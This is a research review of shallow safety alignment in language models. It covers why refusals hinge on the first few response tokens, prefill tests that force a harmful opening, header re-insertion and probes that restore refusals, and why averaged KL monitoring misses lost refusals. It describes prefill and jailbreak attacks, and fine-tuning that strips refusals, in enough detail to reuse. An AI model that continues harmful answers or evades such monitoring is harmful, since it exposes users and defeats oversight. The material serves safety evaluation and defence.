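In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards on responses it generates itself. Once it opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it has little opportunity to learn what to do after a complying opening. If it refuses 999 times in 1,000 and a run samples 64 responses to a request, the chance that any of them starts to comply is about 6%. The reward can already be close to its maximum when the model's behaviour after a complying opening has barely changed.

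This account doesn't rely on any special property of neural networks, and it predicts that different training data would produce a different result. Several later papers instead look for a cause in the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter.

### Harm that the opening has already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises $\lambda$ times the expected harm of a response plus the KL divergence from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first *t* tokens. Young proves that position *t* contributes

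$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm. The second term in the covariance is the parameter change that would make a given token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, and reducing harm gives training no reason to prefer one token to another. Young calls the point after which no token affects the harm the harm horizon. Positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient.

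For less clear-cut cases, Young defines the harm information at a position as the average squared change in expected harm when the token there appears. Its sum over all positions equals the total variance of the harm. Suppose a base model opens with compliance 70% of the time. Its response turns out harmful 90% of the time after a complying opening and 5% of the time after a refusing one. The opening then accounts for about 0.152 of the total variance of 0.229, or two thirds. The size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information there.

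Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and that better optimisation would not fix it. That is right if the opening fully determines the harm. Lambert's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty weights each response's base-model probability by $\exp(-\lambda \times \text{harm})$. This factor is then the same for all continuations of the same opening and cancels out, so the later distributions stay the same as in the base model.

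The conclusion changes if the opening leaves some doubt. Take $\lambda = 5$ in the example above. After a complying opening, the best policy produces a harmful response only

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-5}}{0.9\,e^{-5} + 0.1} \approx 5.7\%$$

of the time, compared with 90% for the base model. The ideal model would back out of most complying openings, which is a large change after the opening. Qi and colleagues' figures suggest that real openings do leave some doubt, since the Llama base model was still unsafe 16.4% of the time after "I cannot". If real models fall short of this ideal, the rarity of complying openings during training is a more likely reason than the objective itself.

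Young also shows that, after training, the KL divergence at each position is at most of the order of $\lambda^2$ times that position's harm information. This result holds for small $\lambda$ and for distributions in an exponential family. It treats each position separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters at every position. It also averages KL over text that the trained model would generate. Qi and colleagues measured KL on harmful answers, which such a model seldom writes, so one KL can be small while the other is large.

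### Predictable continuations

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, assume that text becomes predictable once a response is under way. Specifically, they assume that for any $\epsilon$, the base model gives the next token of the training response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$ after some position. They call this autoregressive consistency and assume it for both refusals and harmful answers.

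A model learns little from a token it already predicts with near certainty. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is $p - 1$, where *p* is the token's probability. For an opening "I" with probability 0.01 the gradient is $-0.99$, and for a later token with probability 0.99 it is $-0.01$. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient of the next-token distribution at late positions is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where *C* limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. They extend this result to many training steps, for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

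The extension needs further limits on curvature and gradient size, and a learning rate small enough to cap the total distance the parameters move. That cap by itself keeps late distributions from changing much.

Measured probabilities fall well short of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing, and they claim support only for a softer version of the assumption. But with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals *C*, which holds for any distribution. The measurements are consistent with a weaker learning signal at later positions, but they don't show that it is close to zero.

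### Incomplete learning at late positions

In an argument first posted as a 2025 preprint, Bach and colleagues claim that gradients weaken at later positions in any autoregressive training. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the gradient. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect early positions receive gradient from more terms of the loss. On this view, safety training starts to change the whole response but doesn't finish the change at later positions.

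Both reasons are informal. In a transformer, the architecture these models use, attention connects any two positions directly, so a longer context doesn't have to mean a longer path for the gradient. A general weakening with position would also affect every kind of fine-tuning. The Qwen team's mathematics models don't easily fit that pattern, because supervised fine-tuning spread their changes over many positions.

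Probabilities sum to one, so if two distributions differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability. The presence of these base-favoured tokens therefore also doesn't show that learning was incomplete.

The training-data explanation requires the fewest assumptions, and predictable continuations probably add to the effect. Neither explanation implies that refusals always depend on the first response tokens.

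### Watching the margin between refusing and complying

KL between a safety-trained model and its base model gives only indirect evidence about individual responses. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) followed individual responses to see how early their outcome becomes visible. They tested four safety-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful prompts, using three kinds of jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's refusals) on each prompt. A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged whether the jailbreak had worked in each of the 720 responses.

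The margin at each step is the average logit of the ten highest-scoring tokens from a list of compliance words, minus the same average for a list of refusal words. A positive margin means the compliance words score higher. The margins for successful and failed jailbreaks, averaged over the first five response tokens, differed by more than one standard deviation.

The five-token margins of successful and failed jailbreaks still overlap a good deal. In a random pair with one of each, the successful jailbreak has the higher margin 77.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.771, where 0.5 is chance). A simple check for refusal keywords scored 0.748, and the two confidence intervals overlap. The margin at the end of the prompt scored 0.680, so the outcome is partly predictable before the model generates its first token, and the first five tokens make it more predictable.

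Averaging the margin over the whole response gave 0.758. With all the models and jailbreaks pooled, later tokens therefore seem to add nothing, but some of the separation may come from differences between those models and jailbreaks. The results within each model favour the opening tokens less.

| Model | AUC, first five tokens | AUC, whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75–0.96 | 0.92–0.98 |
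| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69–0.72 | 0.73–0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63–0.83 | 0.52–0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52–0.63 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Mean of the 12 model–jailbreak pairs | 0.717 | 0.750 |

The ranges cover the three kinds of jailbreak. Two of the Llama results are based on only five and three successful jailbreaks. The whole response still does better on average than the first five tokens, so in some cases the outcome becomes clear only later.

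The margin is close to useless on Qwen2.5. Park and colleagues attribute this to their fixed English word lists (26 refusal entries and 21 compliance entries) and report that lists made for a particular model recover more of the signal. A poor score on Qwen could therefore mean that the lists miss its wording, so it is weak evidence about where its refusals are decided. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also identifies refusal-related tokens separately for each model. The top ten tokens for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B share "I", "fulfill" and "request", but Gemma's list has "cannot" where Llama's has "can" and "'t".

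The study is also observational, so a margin that predicts the outcome may reflect something the prompt has already determined. Because every request was embedded in a jailbreak prompt, the figures may not apply to plain harmful requests, which matter most to a team whose model has lost refusals through ordinary training.

### How far the Llama-2 results generalise

The same general pattern has been found in newer models, though less precisely. Llama 3.1 8B has the same early peak in KL as Llama-2 and Gemma. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their base models on harmful telecom requests, and found that KL was high in the first few tokens and then fell quickly. These fine-tuned models had already lost some of their safety, so a large difference from the base model in the first few tokens does not prove that refusals have survived.

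Evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is thin, and some of it points to exceptions. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that KL from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but very low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies. The model changes most in that assessment and decision, and overwriting the decision makes the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The location of the refusal decision thus depends on the model's training, and in a reasoning model it may come well after the first few tokens.

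The base model has become a less reliable point of comparison. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested base models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of them, Llama-3.1-8B 6.0% and Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, 17.2%. If a base model already refuses some requests, safety training has less to change at the start of the response, so a refusal could still depend on the first few tokens even if the early peak is small. Nguyen and colleagues also trained all three base models in three ways and found that the method affected how the network computes refusals. They did not measure token positions, but the result is another reason not to assume that one model's pattern holds for another.

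A team can test its own model without a base model or outside harmful text. It samples responses to borderline requests, cuts each one after 1, 2, 5 and 20 tokens, generates several continuations from each cut and records the share that refuse. The requests must be borderline because a request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 shows almost no variation. Suppose the model refuses half the time overall, and after five tokens the share of refusing continuations is always either 2% or 98%. The variance in whether the model refuses then falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, so the first five tokens account for 92% of it. If the share is still near 50% after 20 tokens, the decision comes later, and monitoring only the opening would miss it.

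## Testing later positions with prefilled openings

A model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 almost never writes a complying opening, so its own samples contain little evidence of what it would do after one. In a prefill test, the tester sets the first few tokens of the response to the start of a harmful answer, lets the model continue, and records how often it returns to refusing. Qi and colleagues had prefilled base models with refusals, whereas this test gives a safety-trained model a complying opening. The test directly checks behavior at later positions, where low KL only suggested that safety training had changed little.

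### Two probabilities behind one refusal rate

Let *q* be the probability that a model opens by complying with a harmful request, and *s* the probability that it then backs out. Ignoring the few harmful responses that begin with a refusal,

$$P(\text{harmful}) \approx q\,(1-s)$$

An ordinary refusal test measures only the product of *q* and the chance that the model doesn't back out. Suppose one model has a *q* of 0.001 and never backs out, while another has a *q* of 0.01 and backs out nine times in ten. Each gives a harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts. If further training raised *q* to 0.5 in both without changing how often they back out, the first model would give harmful answers 50% of the time and the second 5%.

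A prefill test sets *q* to 1 and estimates *s*. The estimate applies only to the opening the tester supplied, because a model may back out of one harmful opening and continue another.

### Refusals after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the 330 harmful answers they had used for their KL curves. The unsafe rate was near zero without a prefill, 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

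Most of the increase comes from the first five tokens, which fits the claim that the opening largely determines the outcome. But GPT-4 still judged 43% of the responses safe when 40 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled. Some of those may be refusals, and others may have drifted off the question.

The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.4 and 2.5 points. They include variation from random sampling but not from the choice of instructions. With 330 instructions and a rate near 50%, that choice adds a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is too small to interpret.

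Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the test to much longer prefills and newer models. They took harmful answers, averaging over 3,500 tokens, from a model they had deliberately made unsafe. The requests came from HEx-PHI and three similar benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. They had each tested model continue from the first *d* tokens of an answer, then searched the next 50 tokens for keywords indicating a refusal.

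On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill lowered refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% for most of the models, including gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight release. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. With a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of the four benchmarks.

These figures look worse than Llama-2's, but the two studies measure different things. Qi and colleagues count a response that wanders into harmless text as safe, whereas the keyword search counts it as a non-refusal. The search also misses refusals in unusual wording and any that start after the 50-token window. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking off at each token. It would break off within 50 tokens 39% of the time and within 300 tokens 95% of the time, so a model that nearly always stops would appear to usually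 continue. The short window is a much less plausible explanation for rates near zero. If Gemma's true chance of breaking off were even 0.1% per token, the search should have found refusals about 5% of the time.

### Restoring refusals midway

Chat models read a conversation in a fixed format called the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark whose turn it is. The tokens between the user's message and the model's reply form the assistant header. Zhang and colleagues inserted this header again partway through a harmful answer and let the model generate up to 20 more tokens. In many cases, the model refused to continue.

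With the header re-inserted, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B at the same length. The last column comes from a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations at the inserted header as input and generates no text.

| Benchmark | Refusals, prefill alone | Refusals, header re-inserted | Flagged by the probe |
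|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

The header rarely triggers refusals when the content is harmless. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same check during Gemma's responses to seven ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, it produced refusals at most 0.6% of the time. They conclude that a safety-trained model still detects the harm while it writes a harmful answer, and that the header lets this information affect the output.

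A possible simpler explanation for the refusals is that Gemma is responding to the harmful request alone, and the 500 tokens of harmful answer make little difference. The request is still in the context, and Gemma would have refused a plain AdvBench request at the start. A new header starts a new reply, and safety training has its strongest effect on the first tokens of a reply.

The probe gives better evidence that the answer matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained it on harmful and harmless conversations, sampling activations every 25 tokens. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, activations from the two kinds of conversation overlapped before the response began and separated steadily as it grew longer. The separation appeared only at an inserted header, and at the last token of the response itself the two kinds became harder to tell apart. Results on jailbreak prompts support the same conclusion,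 because in those cases the model has already failed to refuse at the start. On 50 AdvBench requests, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Gemma more than half the time on average, and regular checks with the probe cut this to 2%.

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it. On a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the probe flagged nearly every harmful answer, but re-inserting the header restored refusals less reliably. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a model that continues a harmful answer often has the information it needs to stop but lacks a tendency to stop mid-reply. Training can change that tendency without changing what the probe detects.

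### What KL on sampled responses leaves out

Dashboards calculate KL on responses that the current model generates. Split the sequence KL for a harmful request at the opening:

$$D_{\mathrm{seq}} = D_{\text{opening}} + (1-q)\,D_{\text{after refusing}} + q\,D_{\text{after complying}}$$

Any difference in how the two models continue a complying opening is weighted by *q*, the probability that the current model writes such an opening. This problem is separate from dilution over many tokens. Summing KL over the response or reporting it separately at each position would not solve it, because the samples contain almost no text from complying responses at any position.

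Suppose the reference model and the current model both open with compliance once in 1,000 responses. After such an opening, the reference model backs out 60% of the time and the current model 5%. The divergence after a complying opening is then at least

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.60} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.40} \approx 0.70 \text{ nats}$$

but it adds only 0.0007 nats to the sequence KL. In practice a team would probably record nothing, since a few dozen sampled responses to such requests seldom include a complying opening. A prefill test on the same two models would show recovery falling from 60% to 5%.

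Naming the reference model first would not help either, because here it is equally unlikely to write a complying opening.

Qi and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer probability zero but would always complete the answer if that token were present. A second model could also never produce the token but always refuse after it. If the two models agree everywhere else, their sampled responses have identical distributions, and the KL between them is exactly zero in both directions. When the token is prefilled, the first model always complies and the second always refuses.

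In the first example, the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use rises only from 0.4 to 0.95 per 1,000. The difference becomes serious if something later makes complying openings common. At a *q* of 0.2, the reference model would back out often enough to keep harmful answers to 8%, while the current model would produce them 19% of the time.

A KL penalty computed on the same samples has the same gap. It puts almost no direct pressure on *s*, so recovery can weaken as a side effect of learning something else. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B previously trained to recover from harmful openings. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, its refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. The probe on the original Gemma still flagged more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps of the same fine-tuning.

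That experiment used supervised fine-tuning without a KL penalty, and its aim was to compare defences. It shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can quickly remove a model's ability to recover from a harmful opening, but it doesn't show how much an averaged KL would have changed during the same training. To check for this loss in its own run, a team has to prefill a harmful opening, because the model doesn't write one itself.

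### How far a failed test carries over

Because a prefill forces an opening on the model, Llama-2-7B-Chat's high unsafe rates after a prefill do not mean that a user who simply asks will get a harmful answer. To estimate the risk for ordinary users from a prefill result, a team also needs *q*, the probability that the model produces such an opening on its own. If *q* is one in 100,000, even a model that always continues a harmful opening gives a harmful answer about once in 100,000 attempts.

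A model can also start to comply without a prefill. When Qi and colleagues sampled from Llama-2-7B-Chat under varied decoding settings, they got harmful responses for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Prefill results are therefore more relevant to a product that lets users choose the sampling settings than to one that fixes them.

Recovery from a prefill and resistance to jailbreaks are related, but a team can't infer one from the other. Before fine-tuning on Alpaca, the version of Gemma-2-9B used by Zhang and colleagues refused between 47% and 61% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text, far more often than the ordinary version. Yet one kind of jailbreak that rewrites the request succeeded against it 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the ordinary version. The same kind of training did improve Llama-2's resistance to jailbreaks.

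The source of the prefilled text also matters. Both studies used harmful answers written by another model, in wording the tested model might never produce. Frontier models can sometimes detect that they did not write a prefilled passage, and may stop following it for that reason. Such a model could do well on the test and still continue a harmful opening of its own.

Results from long prefills are also harder to interpret. After a 500-token prefill, much of the harm may already be in the supplied text, and the next 50 tokens may be a harmless closing remark. A missing refusal there is less worrying than one after five tokens. Short prefills are closer to what an ordinary user might see, because the model can reach the same point by sampling just a few unlikely tokens.

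The change in the rate between two checkpoints is easier to interpret than the rate at either one, as long as the supplied texts, the length of the continuation and the judge stay the same. With 330 requests and rates near 50%, the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 4 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be noise. Comparing the two checkpoints request by request reduces that error.

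### Prefilling through hosted services

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its decoding and can prefill any text. With a hosted model, whether users can prefill depends on the provider. *Prefill Claude's response*, an older Anthropic guide for developers, recommended prefilling to enforce output formats, skip preambles and keep a role-play character consistent. Prefilling worked only with extended thinking, the model's separate reasoning stage, turned off.

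Anthropic has since restricted prefilling. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 states that prefilling a partial turn is not generally available to external users on Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer model. According to *Create a Message*, Anthropic's current API reference page, a request that ends in a partial reply gets an error from any model that doesn't support prefilling. The one exception is when a model refuses partway through a reply. The caller may then pass the partial text to a fallback model to continue, but the text must match what the first model had already sent.

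The restriction blocks one way to make a response begin by complying, but it does not change how the model behaves after such an opening. It also prevents outsiders from repeating the Claude Sonnet 4 test on Anthropic's newer models, so they depend on what the company publishes.

The June system card reports a different kind of prefill measure. An investigator model ran about 2,900 sessions with each tested model, and in some of them it inserted complete harmful replies earlier in the conversation, written as if the tested model had produced them. A judge model then scored how concerning the tested model's later behaviour was. On this "full-turn prefill susceptibility" measure, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line.

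Anthropic distinguishes full-turn prefilling from partial-turn prefilling, which it calls more powerful and in which the model has to complete an unfinished reply. After a full prefilled turn, the model begins its next reply with a fresh assistant header. Zhang and colleagues created much the same situation by re-inserting the header, which restored most refusals in their tests. A full-turn score therefore mainly reflects the opening tokens of the new reply, and a model could score well but still almost never abandon a harmful reply it had already begun.

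A team that has the model's weights can run the partial-turn test itself, but one that fine-tunes through a hosted service without prefilling can't. It also can't generate new continuations from cut-off responses, because that requires prefilling too. It can still sample many complete responses to borderline requests and group them by their first few tokens. For requests that the model refuses almost every time, the team would have to ask the provider to run the test.

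## Comparing KL with refusals across training runs

The arithmetic shows how many refusals a model could lose while its average KL stays low, but not how often this happens in real training runs. If models with low KL had nearly always kept their refusals, a reviewer could reasonably trust the average even though it can miss such losses. The best evidence for trusting it comes from research on forgetting in general.

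### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested each trained model on six benchmarks of unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of the model's earlier performance, even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but worsened the old ones.

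They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts predicted it consistently, while the size of the weight changes, the sparsity of the updates and the rank of the gradients did not.

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes for this relationship comes from a toy experiment. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. The 0.96 is for a quadratic curve fitted to forgetting on the clothing against KL on the digits, and runs with both training methods fell on the same curve. For the language models, the same kind of fit gave 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

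In the toy experiment, many ways of labelling the digits were equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which labelling needed the least KL, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This intervention gives better evidence than a correlation would that a small KL protects earlier skills, at least in a network simple enough for the calculation.

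However, the six benchmarks test common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, not refusals. The KL is also forward KL, with the original model as the first argument, whereas training dashboards usually show estimates of reverse KL.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. Each model learned by imitating answers from Llama-3.3-70B, by imitating its own correct answers, or through GRPO. For the smaller model in each family, they report the forward KL, estimated on 100 prompts, and the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training.

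| Model and training task | Llama-3.3-70B's answers: KL / drop | Own answers: KL / drop | GRPO: KL / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 61.1 / 26.2 | 52.4 / 6.9 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 48.4 / 28.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 796.7 / 25.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 47.8 / 6.2 | 25.0 / 3.0 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
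| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 9.2 / 11.9 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 846.6 / 29.5 | 896.1 / 19.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement. The correlation between KL and drop is 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an R² of 0.27. This isn't strictly comparable with the R² of 0.71 from a quadratic fit, which is more flexible. The very large arithmetic values don't explain the weak correlation, because the rank correlation is still only 0.54. With 18 runs, the estimate of 0.52 is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.79.

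KL separates GRPO from supervised fine-tuning, since GRPO has both the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. It is a poor guide for comparing the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, where the run with the higher KL had the smaller drop in four of six rows. KL also has no consistent scale across tasks. One Qwen run lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while a Llama run with a KL of 70.6 lost nothing, so no single KL limit would have separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

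Someone monitoring a GRPO run mostly needs to tell one GRPO checkpoint from another. The six GRPO runs provide little evidence on whether KL can do this, because refusals fell by no more than 1.6 points in any run, while KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6.

### Refusals inside an average

Unlike *RL's Razor*, *Retaining by Doing* tested safety. The drop it reports is an average over five tasks, including two safety test sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. It gives no separate figures for those two, so readers can't tell how much of any drop came from them.

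The average still makes a collapse on the safety sets unlikely, because a loss of 50 points on both with an average drop of zero would require gains of 33 points on each of the other three tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on instruction following with GRPO, the average drop was 3.4 points. If the other three tasks stayed level, the safety sets lost an average of 8.5 points each. They could also have lost nothing, or more than 8.5 points if the model improved elsewhere.

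This suggests that using reinforcement learning to teach a narrow skill does not usually destroy a model's safety behaviour, although an 8-point loss would matter a great deal in a product. It is weaker evidence that KL is a useful monitor. Chen and colleagues repeated their GRPO runs without a KL penalty and found much the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. They attribute GRPO's low forgetting to training on the model's own current samples, which could also explain the low KL.

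Of the work discussed here, these GRPO runs come closest to what a reviewer needs, because they train for a skill and include both KL and a measure that covers safety. But neither they nor the runs in *RL's Razor* include KL by token position, so readers can't check whether the model's distributions over the opening tokens shifted while total KL stayed small.

### A low KL in a safety-training run

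Latif and colleagues logged per-token KL during a GRPO run intended to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. They trained on 800 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, with a KL penalty weight of 0.04. The logged k3 average stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Responses averaged 748 tokens over the first 20 steps and 793 over the last 20. On 200 held-out harmful prompts, with eight responses to each, the unsafe rate was 15.44% before training and 15.25% after.

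The trainer averages k3 over all the tokens in a batch, so multiplying by the mean response length gives the average total per response:

$$0.0019 \times 750 \approx 1.4 \text{ nats}$$

At a KL of 1.4 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the unsafe rate to move by up to 84 percentage points. The two-outcome formula is tighter but still permits any unsafe rate from 0% to about 91%. To guarantee a change of no more than 5 points, the logged average would have had to stay below 0.0000067, nearly 300 times lower than the level it reached.

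Even the loose guarantee doesn't apply to the test. The trainer measured KL on training prompts preceded by a safety system prompt, while the test used other prompts without one. The trainer also sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95 but scored the tokens under the full distribution, so k3 no longer estimated the true KL. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that the small logged values do not bound the change in the unsafe rate in ordinary chat.

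This run trained for safety with a reward that favoured refusing, and the unsafe rate barely moved, so it is not an example of refusals declining while KL stays flat. It illustrates only that KL does not guarantee safety, since the same reading would have been compatible with a much safer model or a far more dangerous one.

The model may also have changed in other ways. Its score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%. It failed 16 problems that it had solved before training and solved 6 that it had failed, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). On 14 of the 16, it never reached a final answer. If the decline is real, the model's mathematics performance dropped noticeably even though its KL on safety prompts looked negligible.

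The same run also shows that the measured unsafe rate can be unreliable. Before settling on eight responses per prompt, Latif and colleagues twice tested the same checkpoints with a single greedy response per prompt. In the first test, the trained model gave 20 unsafe responses out of 200 and the original model gave 14, a 3-point deterioration. In the second, with identical settings, the trained model's unsafe rate was 5.5 points lower than the original's. Tiny numerical differences can change one token and then the rest of the response, even though greedy decoding is repeatable in principle. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the 95% interval for the change was −1.9 to +1.6 points, which is narrow enough to exclude a large deterioration.

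### Refusals lost within a few steps

In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, refusals disappeared, and KL figures are available for every position. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, in batches of 64, so six steps covered the data about four times. The last two columns below use the two-outcome formula to give the minimum KL needed to produce each of their unsafe rates.

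| Steps | Unsafe rate | Minimum sequence KL (nats) | Minimum per token, 300-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.42 | 0.0014 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 2.67 | 0.0089 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 3.32 | 0.011 |

To locate the change, Qi and colleagues had each fine-tuned model respond to the HEx-PHI requests and measured the KL divergence of its next-token distributions from those of the original chat model. The per-token values were much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Unlike the values in their comparison of chat and base models, these add up to a sequence KL, because the fine-tuned model generated the text.

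The training loss and its gradient were also largest at the start, where the chat model gave the harmful answers a very low probability.

In the second row of the table, the unsafe rate rose fifteenfold in two steps. The smallest KL that could account for this rise is 0.0014 nats per token, or 0.0006 if responses are 750 tokens long. The GRPO run by Latif and colleagues logged KL values up to about 0.0019 with no measurable change in safety. A KL reading of that size therefore can't distinguish a run that has left safety unchanged from one that has already lost a fifth of its refusals.

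The true averaged KL after two steps was probably higher than the minimum, since fine-tuning changes wording as well as decisions. The experiment shows that measuring KL at each token position would have revealed where the change was. Qi and colleagues don't give an average over tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that someone watching averaged KL on a dashboard would have missed the loss of refusals.

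The experiment is also an extreme case. The training data contained only harmful answers, so training directly lowered the probability of opening with a refusal, and a large change in the first few tokens was almost inevitable. Most teams that fine-tune a model use ordinary data, and their models' refusals might erode in some other way.

### Losing refusals to harmless data

*SafeCOMM* shows that fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers about telecommunications standards and engineering can make a model respond unsafely more often. The table shows how often the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B judged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses unsafe on one set of telecom-related harmful requests and two sets of general harmful requests.

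| Fine-tuning data | TeleHarm (telecom) | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| TSpecLLM, 80 examples | 16.0% | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| TeleQnA, 8,000 examples | 16.0% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| TeleData, 600,000 examples | 22.0% | 27.0% | 14.1% |

The smallest dataset caused most of the decline in refusals that the second one did, with a hundredth of the examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started from a lower rate, went from 2.3% to 14.0% on TeleHarm after the same training. Five passes through 80 examples in batches of 32 take no more than 15 updates, so a team that tests refusals only every few hundred updates could miss the whole decline.

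The KL curves in *SafeCOMM* compare each fine-tuned model with the base model, so a higher KL suggests that more of the safety training has survived. The model with the 80 examples stayed furthest from the base model, followed by the TeleQnA model and then the TeleData model. Ranking the models from safest to least safe by their unsafe rates on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI gives the same order. This agreement is encouraging for position-resolved KL, but it rests on three models, and the differences between the two smaller datasets are about a point or less, which is too small to interpret.

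Only one curve compares a model with its safety-trained starting point, and that model's safety had been repaired by merging some of its layers with those of a safer model. Its next-token distributions closely matched the starting model's from the first token onwards. Repaired models had unsafe rates of 4.5% to 5.2% on TeleHarm, close to Llama-3.1's starting rate. There are no corresponding curves for the damaged models, so we can't tell what KL monitoring would show as refusals disappear.

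Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DataShield* that fine-tuning on harmless data, such as questions about radio frequencies, weakens refusals by making a model more compliant in general, without damaging its ability to recognise harm. They found one direction in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another that separates harmful answers from refusals. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers, so a model's activations can shift along one without shifting much along the other.

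After harmless fine-tuning, the activations at the end of harmful prompts moved well towards compliance. They hardly moved along the other direction, and harmful and harmless requests still formed separate clusters. This agrees with *Any-Depth Alignment*, whose probe still detected harmful answers after a model had stopped refusing. The shift towards compliance was also visible before the model wrote its first token, as one would expect if refusals are lost in the opening of the response.

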